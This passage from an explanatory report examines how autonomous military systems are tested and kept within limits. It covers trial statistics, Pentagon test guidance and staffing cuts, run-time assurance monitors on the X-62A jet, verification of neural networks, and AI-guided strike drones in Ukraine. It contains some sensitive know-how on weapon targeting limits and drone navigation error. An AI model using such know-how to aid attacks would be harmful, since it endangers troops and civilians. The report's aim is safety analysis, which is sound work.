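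Many updates change very little, so discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be too strict. Testers can use Bayesian statistics to give earlier trials partial credit, for example by counting 1,000 trials of the previous version as 500 of the new one. But someone has to choose how much credit to give, and a company that wants approval has a reason to be generous. Earlier trials should probably get less credit after a neural network is retrained than after a small correction to ordinary code.

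### What stretches a test budget

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the weather, terrain, traffic, teammates and enemy actions an autonomous system may encounter could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers cannot try them all, so the guidebook recommends several ways to learn more from the trials they can run.

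In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose seven conditions matter, each with two settings, such as towed or free, calm or rough water, and a strong or weak radio link. There are 128 combinations, but a well-chosen set of eight runs includes every possible pair of settings. If the engine always started when the boat was under tow with a weak link, testers would see it happen in those eight runs. They could miss a fault that needs three particular settings together. Eight clean runs are also almost no evidence that a failure is rare, because they leave an upper limit of 31 percent on the failure rate. Designed experiments are best for finding out which conditions matter, so that testers can concentrate later trials on those conditions.

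Simulation can cover far more cases. The Department of Defense describes simulators that run faster than real time and can test software in trillions of scenarios. It recommends alternating between large, cheap batches of simulated runs and a few accurate live tests. When their results differ, the simulation usually contains a mistaken assumption, which engineers should correct before running the batch again. Some autonomy software works properly only at normal speed, though, which removes much of the advantage.

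Simulated runs are weaker evidence that a failure is rare than their number suggests. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of real failures that the simulator misses. Suppose a boat completes a million simulated tows without a failure, and the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of 299 live tows. The live tows show only that the simulator is wrong in at most 1 percent of cases, so the upper limit on the boat's real failure rate is still about 1 percent. If none of the 299 live tows failed, they would support that limit without any simulation. Engineers can argue for a lower limit by checking parts of the simulator separately, such as its models of waves and radio delays, but that argument depends on whether they have modelled everything that matters. For example, a simulator that delivers every command correctly would never have shown a boat starting its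 engine by mistake.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Software can look for conditions in which a small change makes the boat behave very differently, because failures often occur near such conditions. Testers can feed the boat invalid commands, cut its network connection or overload its computer, then check that it stops safely. For the June accident, the obvious test would have been to send a start command to a boat under tow.

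Suppose a fault causes one failure in 10,000 runs overall, and only in conditions that make up 1 percent of real use. A thousand random runs would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it. If testers searched for those conditions and found them, the next thousand runs there would produce about ten failures. They could then multiply 10/1,000 by 1 percent to get the overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Finding a failure this way proves that it can happen, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have searched in the wrong places.

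Testers can also gather evidence after the boats enter service. The Department of Defense suggests certifying an autonomous system for a few tasks at first and adding more as evidence accumulates, much as human trainees earn qualifications. A drone boat might begin with surveillance in closed waters, then work near crewed vessels, and only later carry weapons near them. If 50 boats each ran for 600 hours a year without a serious failure, the upper limit on the rate of serious failures after one year would be 1 in 10,000 per hour. This evidence comes from real conditions, which no range or simulator can fully reproduce, but sailors bear the risk while it accumulates. It is useful only if crews record uneventful hours and near misses as well as accidents.

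### Pentagon guidance

The Department of Defense distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers find and correct faults while they build a system, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary units can use the system in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

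Developmental testers received two guidebooks in 2025: the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February, and the one on autonomous systems in September. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a June briefing on the first guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited people to help with a second version, but no published successor could be found.

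The September guidebook addresses a weakness that the drone-boat accidents may have exposed. It warns that parts that appear to work well separately may not work properly together, so testers should start with single components and build up to complete systems and teams. It also recommends involving testers from the time a programme writes its requirements. But the guidebook is only advisory, and the Department of Defense does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. It also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as software that only labels tracks for a gunner.

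*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) treats testing as an indirect form of human control. Direct control depends on whether an operator can override the machine, and indirect control depends on how far people can trust its performance. The captain of the towing boat had no time for direct control. When people have to rely on indirect control, it matters a lot who judges the tests.

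### Cuts at the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons the services had tested badly. The office oversees the services' operational tests and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

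In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing an independent check. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight objected in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the order also ended the use of contractors who had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

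A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found support for both sides. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. The officers who assess individual weapons said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

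Much of this evidence is the opinion of staff whose office had just lost most of its people, though they also know the work best. GAO's summary does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. The drone-boat accidents happened only weeks after the order, and no public evidence connects them to it. Even a well-staffed test office does not guarantee safety, because developers may leave a known fault uncorrected, as Patriot's did.

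In August 2026 members of the House and Senate armed services committees demanded that Hegseth reverse the cuts. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites GAO's finding that the testing office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30. That drop is larger than the earlier figures suggest, probably because some posts were vacant. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to fielding, known as the middle tier of acquisition. Some of its staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid operational tests.

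Congress has pushed back by requiring the secretary, in the defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In another law's explanatory statement, it told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

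The letter also complained that by 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports on test findings for major weapons had disappeared from its website. Without them, infantry, allied commanders and outside engineers will find it harder to learn what a weapon's tests showed, let alone how many trials it passed and under what conditions.

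## The X-62A test jet and safety software that overrides a learned pilot

When testers cannot run enough trials to show that a learned controller almost never fails, engineers can use run-time assurance to limit the harm when it does. They add a simple, checked monitor that takes over before the controller breaks a safety limit. The US Air Force has tried this on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter rebuilt for flight-control experiments. Learned controllers have flown the jet in practice combat under an older safety system, and a human pilot has tried to defeat a newer one.

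### Practice dogfights over California

In September 2023, a learned controller flew the X-62A in practice combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called the September tests the first of their kind in the air. DARPA ran them with the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. Learned controllers had first flown the jet in December 2022, making 12 flights that month according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Defense News (2024) reported that more flights followed in April 2023 and that the practice combat in September lasted two weeks.

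*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's account, reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The pilots worked up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That speed is probably the rate at which the two jets closed. If so, jets on a collision course would have been just over a second from impact. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 flights before the dogfights. The Air Force's version, which counts 21 flights in total, is more likely to be right because DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the same total from a Defense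 Department update.

The controllers had learned by trial and error in billions of simulated runs, with rewards for correct actions. Early versions beat human pilots in simulation, but they had not yet learned the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The team added those rules before the live flights. Even then, according to officials cited in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), gaps remained between simulation and flight, and the controllers sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

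A speaker in a DARPA video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* said there were "no violations of the training rules". The Air Force's general rules for practice air combat, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), usually require jets to stay at least 500 feet apart. If the X-62A flew under that rule, its closest pass was at four times the required distance.

The claim is encouraging, but it comes from the people who ran the programme, and 21 flights without a violation is a small sample. By the clean-run formula, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent of flights. The evidence for any one version of the software is weaker still, because engineers changed it almost daily, sometimes while the jet waited to take off, and the pilots switched between versions in the air.

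Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disengage the controller, but they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Officials would not disclose who won.

### The safety trips

Besides its safety pilots, the jet has a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

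The trips were probably separate from the learned controllers, as The Air Current reported after interviewing Gray, although TWZ described them as part of the controllers. Gray said the team left the trips unchanged when it installed what he called "completely unproven robots". Because the trips were separate, engineers could rewrite the controller every day without having to prove again that the trips worked. Gray said every flight therefore counted as low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

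Nobody has published how often the system tripped. Officials told reporters that the safety pilots never had to take over, which suggests that the system rarely or never tripped in the dogfights. That would be a good result for the controllers, but it would also mean that the dogfights hardly tested whether the system trips when it should.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance has four parts: a controller that nobody needs to trust, a monitor, a backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify, and a rule for switching between them. A basic version repeats these steps many times a second:

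1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a hard turn to the right.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that predicted point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks that it stays inside every limit.
4. If it does, the command goes through. If it does not, the backup takes over at once.

The third step is essential because an aircraft can be within a limit and already be unable to avoid breaking it. Suppose a jet is 200 metres above its minimum altitude and descending at 100 metres a second. If it needs five seconds to level off, at an average descent of 50 metres a second, it will lose 250 metres and end up 50 metres below the minimum. A monitor that checked only the current altitude would not detect the problem in time.

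Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write the definition in this form, with simplified notation here:

*H(x) = min { b(x_T), the lowest value of h(x_t) for t from 0 to T }*

In this formula, *x* is the aircraft's current state, including its position, altitude, heading and bank, and *x_t* is its predicted state *t* seconds after the backup starts. The function *h* gives the margin to the nearest limit and is negative when the aircraft breaks one. The function *b* is at least zero once the backup has reached a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as level flight away from a boundary. The safe set contains every state where *H(x)* is at least zero.

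This works only if the backup can keep the aircraft in the safe set from any point inside it. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. If the monitor lets through only commands that lead to another point in the set, the backup can always keep the aircraft safe, however badly the learned controller behaves. The proof assumes an accurate model of the aircraft, correct sensor readings and a working backup, but it requires no knowledge of the neural network.

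### When to switch

Suppose that a drone and a crewed jet are closing at 300 metres a second. The drone's software takes 0.5 seconds to react, its turn away takes 4 seconds, and it must never come within 150 metres of the other aircraft, roughly the 500-foot training rule. If the closing speed stays the same until the turn is complete, which is a cautious assumption, the distance at which the backup must take over is

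*D = 300 × (0.5 + 4) + 150 = 1,500 metres.*

If the measured distance could be wrong by 100 metres, the switch has to happen at 1,600 metres. A drone that switched at 1,400 metres could pass 50 metres from the crewed jet, and one that switched at 1,200 metres could hit it.

The time needed to turn depends on speed and bank angle. In a level turn, the heading changes at a rate of *g* tan *φ* / *V*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *φ* the bank angle and *V* the speed. At 200 metres a second and 75 degrees of bank, a jet turns about 42 degrees in 4 seconds. At 60 degrees of bank, the same turn takes about 8.6 seconds. A drone that carries heavy weapons and may not bank so steeply must therefore switch much earlier.

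| Situation | Switch at |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 1,500 m |
| Distance uncertain by 100 m | 1,600 m |
| Other jet's reported position is one second old | 1,800 m |
| Gentler turn of 8.6 seconds | about 2,900 m |
| Closing at 1,200 miles an hour | about 2,600 m |
| Flying in formation, closing at 10 m/s | 195 m |

A drone that always turned away at the largest of these distances, 2,900 metres, could not fly in formation. In the basic case, it would also break off almost five seconds sooner than necessary, perhaps while defending the crewed jet. An unnecessary turn can create a new danger if a third aircraft is on that side, and pilots who see many false alarms will want to switch the monitor off.

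A rule based only on distance would also have interrupted the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes about 2.5 kilometres before their closest point. Two jets approaching each other on parallel paths 610 metres apart will not collide, even though they close very fast. A monitor that predicts both paths can allow the pass and still intervene if one jet turns towards the other. The prediction depends on what the other pilot does, so the monitor must allow for the sharpest turn that pilot could make.

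### A pilot tries to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues flew a more flexible monitor, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. It doesn't switch abruptly. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's, and the backup's share of control is

*λ = exp(−β × H)*

when *H* is positive, where *β* sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. With an invented *β* of 0.01 per metre, the backup would have 5 percent of the control at a margin of 300 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and all of it at zero. The backup manoeuvre was a level half-turn, to the left or right depending on which was shorter.

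A human pilot flew these tests and was told to try to break the limits. In one, he tried to push the jet through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. In others, he flew towards an invisible boundary, rolled towards it after the monitor had turned the jet away, and pulled hard on the stick. Over five flights, Guardrails passed all 14 planned tests and kept the jet within its altitude limits and boundaries.

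With the safety monitor running, the measured g-force still exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The overshoots show that a mathematical guarantee can hold for the model but fail slightly on the aircraft. Setting the monitor's limit slightly below 4 g would have prevented them. The guardrails also intervened well before the jet reached the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against them. Singletary and colleagues accepted some of this to leave the pilot partly in control.

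All 14 tests succeeded, but even if they were independent and alike, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 19 percent. The tests and the proof together are stronger evidence, because the tests check whether the model is close enough to the real aircraft for the proof to be useful.

The flights did not test avoidance of other aircraft, the protection that matters most to crewed jets nearby, which was left for future work. They also did not use a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had combined both in simulation, with a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A. After some tuning, its monitor prevented collisions and boundary violations, though a simulation cannot reproduce the unexpected behavior that the real aircraft showed.

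In April 2026 the Air Force tested what it called enhanced safety rules on the X-62A, along with an autonomous controller from an outside supplier. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says the rules are meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, but does not report how often the rules intervened.

### Proving the network itself safe

Engineers could do without a monitor if they could use formal verification to prove that the neural network never gives a dangerous command. A test checks one input at a time, while a proof covers every input in a range, such as all distances from 500 to 2,000 metres combined with all closing speeds up to 300 metres a second.

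A common method passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. If a unit subtracts one input from another, and each can be anything from 0 to 1, the result must lie between −1 and 1. The calculation is quick, but it doesn't track how the numbers are related. If both inputs are the same measurement, the true result is always zero, yet the method still gives a range of −1 to 1. After many layers, the range may be so wide that it includes dangerous commands the network would never produce.

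An exact method avoids this by considering the on and off cases of each unit separately. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification software can rule out most combinations without examining them, but the work still tends to grow steeply with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

A proof about one command also does not cover a whole flight, because each command changes the input to the next decision. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second makes 200 in ten seconds of combat. A proof about the flight has to cover every position the jet might reach, and small uncertainties accumulate from one decision to the next. Airborne collision avoidance is easier to verify because the choice depends mainly on where the other aircraft is and how it is moving. Researchers have studied the verification of such systems extensively.

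The Defense Department wrote in a 2024 programme update, quoted by DefenseScoop, that the X-62A team had trained and tested its controllers for compliance with the rules "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". Colonel James Valpiani, who led the test pilot school, said in the DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned controllers for flight-critical systems. No published proof for a learned air-combat controller could be found as of late 2026.

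Even a successful proof would apply only to one version of the network, and the X-62A's controllers changed almost every day. A proof about the monitor and backup remains valid after each change, as long as the aircraft stays the same. So for the next several years, run-time assurance is probably the better way to enforce limits such as distance and altitude. Verification could still help with small learned components, including any that engineers are tempted to put inside the monitor.

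### What the monitor cannot measure

Run-time assurance can enforce a limit only if the aircraft can measure how close it is to breaking that limit. The aircraft can measure altitude, distance, speed, g-force and position relative to a boundary, but it cannot determine whether another aircraft is friendly unless a sensor or message identifies it. If target-recognition software labels a friendly jet as an enemy, as it can with unfamiliar vehicles, the monitor will let the drone attack the jet from a safe distance and altitude.

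Some rules about weapons can be written as geometric limits. The monitor could block a shot whenever a known friendly aircraft is within, say, 10 degrees of the line of fire. The X-62A team trained its controllers to respect a similar rule about clear avenues of fire. But this rule protects only friendly aircraft whose positions are available to the monitor. On the Gettysburg, where the crew lost track of which jets were friendly, the monitor would have used the same wrong information. Collision avoidance is more robust because a drone should avoid hitting any aircraft, friendly or not.

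The monitor also fails if its measurements are wrong. If it uses the same satellite navigation as the learned controller, jamming can mislead both. Until recently, tests on the X-62A had barely covered such problems. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

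In April 2026 tests, a controller used live data from an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. The new tests showed that the controller could steer using a real sensor, but did not require it to decide whether the T-38 was friendly.

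### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly and fight beside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts to Anduril for the YFQ-44A and General Atomics for the FQ-42. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force now wants at least 500 by that year. In October an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a YFQ-44A in flight, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. As of late September, the FQ-42 had not yet fired a live missile, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

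The Air Force describes the jets as semi-autonomous. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode does not need senior review, so the label could determine how much outside checking the software gets. A software update that let the jet choose its own targets would end that exemption, even if the jet looked the same.

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies the mission (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reported that six companies had been selected for this software. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* described a continuing competition with three other firms. By 28 September, the general in charge of buying fighters said the choice of a supplier was close.

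Separate software lets the Air Force replace a poor controller without replacing the jet. It also makes an independent monitor more valuable, because the monitor can stay the same when the controller's supplier changes. The monitor should preferably come from a different supplier and run on its own computer, so that one mistake doesn't disable both it and the controller. Moving the monitor to a different aircraft is harder. General Atomics says its software architecture has flown on several types of aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work*, but each type turns differently. Engineers would have to recalculate and retest the monitor's switching distances for each type, and again for each new load of weapons.

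The U.S. Air Force's 2022 training rules give some idea of how close the jets might come. They require a crewed aircraft to stay at least 1,000 feet from a remotely piloted one even when it has both radio and visual contact, and farther away when it does not. A monitor that enforced 1,000 feet in the basic case above would have to take over at about 1,650 metres. The rules were written for remotely piloted aircraft, though, and a pilot in combat may be too busy to watch several drones.

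The biggest difference between a CCA and the X-62A is that a CCA has no pilot aboard to take over after a safety trip, and the F-22 pilot may be out of radio contact. The Air Force has kept a pilot aboard its next test aircraft, a group of ordinary F-16s modified for learned controllers. DARPA (2026) reported in July that the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. ExecutiveGov mentioned no separate monitor or backup in its account of the October flight, but the Air Force may have both and not have described them publicly.

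The backup on a CCA has to do more than stabilise the jet. A half-turn followed by level flight is a good recovery when a pilot is aboard to decide what to do next. An uncrewed jet that circles after its controller fails is safe only until its fuel runs out. Its backup must be able to fly it home clear of other aircraft and land it, or crash it where nobody is underneath. The backup also needs to make the weapons safe before turning towards base, where air defences may not yet have identified the jet as friendly.

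## AI-guided drones in Ukraine and the use of limits on area, time and target

Engineers can give an expensive uncrewed jet a separate safety monitor and a backup that flies it home, but many AI-guided drones in Ukraine are cheap and make only one flight. The people who launch them protect their own side mainly by limiting where, when and at what kind of target a drone may strike. Directive 3000.09 requires limits on time and area for US weapons, and the war provides some evidence of how well such limits work under heavy jamming and along a moving front.

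### Who picks the target

Usually, an operator finds and marks a target through the drone's camera, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both sides now do this routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert writing in Salon, thought that drones with such functions were still a small percentage of the millions both sides had used.

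As the human check, a person looks at a particular vehicle and decides to attack it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the software continues the attack. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank after interference had disrupted its link. But without a link, an operator who realises the vehicle is friendly cannot call the drone off. At 20 metres a second, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for the software's lock to slip from an enemy vehicle to a friendly one passing close by.

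In the other arrangement, people choose an area and a category of object, and the software finds and picks the target, which nobody checks before the strike. Jamming the control link doesn't stop the drone, which may not have one. McAuliffe describes the V2U, a drone that Russia reportedly fielded in early 2025. Versions that Ukraine recovered late that year no longer carried the communications equipment an operator would need. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone of this kind in Crimea but had not mass-produced it. That use seems to conflict with the defence ministry's rules, which McAuliffe says require humans to verify targets in the final stages.

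### An area that people drew

A Swedish trial in January 2026 shows what people can still decide when software picks the target. The drone came from ALMA, a BAE Systems Bofors programme to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches for a target before attacking it. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the software. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. People also set the mission parameters and pressed the start button. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

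A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone and did not have to intervene. The trial is good evidence that the software can finish such a mission by itself, but weaker evidence that the limits work. A harder test would have put the most valuable vehicle just outside the permitted area and cut the link, but neither account mentions such a test.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a similar system, which the company demonstrated at Karlskoga in fog and snow at −18°C. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. If a more important target appears, it can switch to it without asking anybody. Both functions are useful against an enemy who hides, but they are dangerous near friendly troops, because the vehicle the drone finds at the old position may not be the one it lost. Scaleout reports that its position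 estimates came within one to two metres of the target, but a vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves more than eight metres every second, so an estimate is soon out of date.

An advantage of an area limit is that it doesn't depend on the model that recognises targets. Scaleout says its platform can send updated models to a whole swarm of drones without manual intervention. A new model might mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, as the old model could under distribution shift, but if separate software enforced the area limit, the drones could not attack friendly vehicles outside it.

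Limits on the type of target are less dependable, because they still rely on the recogniser and a category like "armoured vehicle" includes both armies' vehicles. Scaleout's demonstration used three narrower types: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Such a list protects friendly troops fairly well if their own vehicles of those types stay far behind the front, but hardly at all if the drone drifts back over its own side.

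### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that people had sent the drone to that station and that its software then selected what to hit, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise.

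Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage, but some of it is physical. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two of them contained a small Nvidia computer, which the company identified from photographs. The data on it was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they found stored images of the terrain and code listing the types of target.

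Experts disagree about how autonomous the strike was. Kramer calls the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls its targeting "less comprehensive" than the V2U's, because people had selected the station and the software picked only the aim point. Under the American definitions, the drone's classification depends on whether a petrol station counts as one target or as an area containing several.

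The recogniser may not have been at fault either. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station. It could therefore have had the right area and the right target and still killed people who were not its target, because restricting what a drone may aim at does not control where it crashes. Whoever sets the area for a drone with no link to an operator should include every place it could plausibly hit on the way in, and check each for friendly troops and civilians.

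Without a radio link, nobody could try to turn the drone away, though a link might not have saved anyone, since a pilot could have hit the same wall or lost the signal to jamming. Kramer also reports that some of these drones did not explode on impact. An armed drone lying in a field near the front endangers soldiers from either side who walk through it.

The strike is poor evidence about fratricide, because Russia was unlikely to have troops near the petrol station. The Crimean attacks that Fedorov described were also in enemy-held territory. Both sides may have so far used such drones mainly where the risk to their own troops is low. That would be sensible, but it would leave little experience of how the drones behave near friendly troops.

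### Ukrainian troops against their own drones

Most of the available evidence on friendly fire is about people attacking friendly drones. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying a Business Insider report, describes soldiers who shoot at any drone they see, jam every radio-controlled drone in the area, or cut the cables of fibre-optic drones with scissors, knives or their bare hands. One soldier said everyone in his unit carried scissors for this. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. He also thought it might be better to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away.

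Some of the jamming is accidental. Baker, also for Business Insider, quotes a Ukrainian drone operator who said that many Ukrainian drones use the same frequencies as Russian ones. So a jammer aimed at Russia's Zala reconnaissance drones can also bring down Ukraine's Shark. Crews of interceptor drones, which chase other drones, make mistakes too. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist quoted in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, blamed this on how little time they have to identify a target.

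Russian troops seem to have the same trouble. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* reports that mobile fire groups often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in making the Russians look foolish, but the explanation is plausible. DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine* describes a tank unit that brought down artillery drones returning from a mission with an anti-drone rifle.

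Friendly fire appears to be less of a problem for ground robots than for drones. Oleh Fedoryshyn, head of research at the manufacturer DevDroid, told Business Insider there had been some friendly-fire errors, but called them "small accidents". He did not believe soldiers deliberately fired on the robots out of confusion. DevDroid has a commercial reason to play down accidents, but soldiers probably do have more time to recognise a ground robot than a drone diving at them.

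UNIAN reports that it is unclear how many drones Ukraine loses to its own side, and no public count of soldiers hurt by friendly AI-guided drones could be found. The number of lost drones is a poor measure of the risk to people, because soldiers can have good reason to bring down friendly drones. Suppose that 100 drones costing $1,000 each fly close to a trench, and that 90 are friendly and ten hostile. Soldiers who bring down all of them lose $90,000 of their own equipment but stop ten attacks that could each have killed someone, so it makes sense for them to do it. Attacking every possible target is much harder to justify for a drone that has to decide whether to attack a vehicle, because mistaking a friendly vehicle for a hostile one could kill its crew.

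Destroying friendly drones can still endanger people indirectly. A unit that loses its reconnaissance drone may not see an attack coming, or may fire on a neighbouring unit whose position the drone would have shown.

Automatic guidance in the last seconds of an attack also weakens an improvised safeguard. Soldiers who see a friendly drone coming at them by mistake can now jam it or cut its cable. Neither method will stop a drone designed to finish its attack without a link, so the soldiers would have to shoot it down or take cover. Armies that want their own troops to be able to stop such a drone need to build in a stop command that works at very short range and that the enemy cannot copy.

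### Flight times, corridors and shared maps

Drone operators sometimes message neighbouring units to agree on a time and direction for a safe flight. This is cheap and needs no equipment on the drone, but it fails if the message does not reach everyone with a gun or a jammer, or if the drone comes back late or by a different route.

Ukraine also has Delta, an online system that shows commanders a shared map of the battle, including Russian targets. UNIAN notes that one layer of the map, which tracks Ukrainian drones, could reduce friendly fire. How much this helps soldiers in a trench depends on whether they can open the map, whether every unit enters its flights, and how old the information is. When a drone is 100 metres away, a soldier has no time to consult a map, so someone has to pass on the information beforehand.

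The most important safeguard for drones that pick their own targets is restricting them to an area with no friendly troops. However, an advancing unit can enter the area between the commander's approval of the mission and the drone's strike. So can soldiers who are lost or retreating, and they are the least likely to have reported where they are.

A drone can also misplace the boundary. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. A drone that gets lost can correct its position estimate when it recognises a landmark such as a crossroads, but the error grows between corrections. If it grows by 2 percent of the distance flown, an invented but reasonable figure, the estimate will be 400 metres off after 20 kilometres of featureless snow. The boundary will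 be off by the same amount, and software that checks the drone's estimated position against it will not detect the error. Old images make this worse, because shelling may have destroyed the buildings that the drone needs to correct its position.

### How far troops can move before the strike

Suppose that a drone has to find and attack vehicles in an area 5 kilometres away. It flies at 20 metres a second, roughly the speed in Scaleout's demonstration, and arrives after 250 seconds. It then searches for 200 seconds, as in the ALMA trial. The strike comes 7.5 minutes after launch, and the map of friendly positions was already some minutes old when the drone took off. If friendly troops can move at speed *v*, they must be at least this far from the edge of the area when somebody last updates the map:

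*D = v × (t_map + t_flight + t_search) + e*

Here *t_map* is the age of the map at launch, and *e* allows for navigation error and the reach of the explosion. The table uses assumed values of 300 metres for *e*, 5 kilometres an hour for walking speed and 30 kilometres an hour for vehicle speed.

| Age of the map at launch | Time from update to strike | Safe distance, troops on foot | Safe distance, troops in vehicles |
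|---|---|---|---|
| Just updated | 7.5 minutes | 0.9 km | about 4 km |
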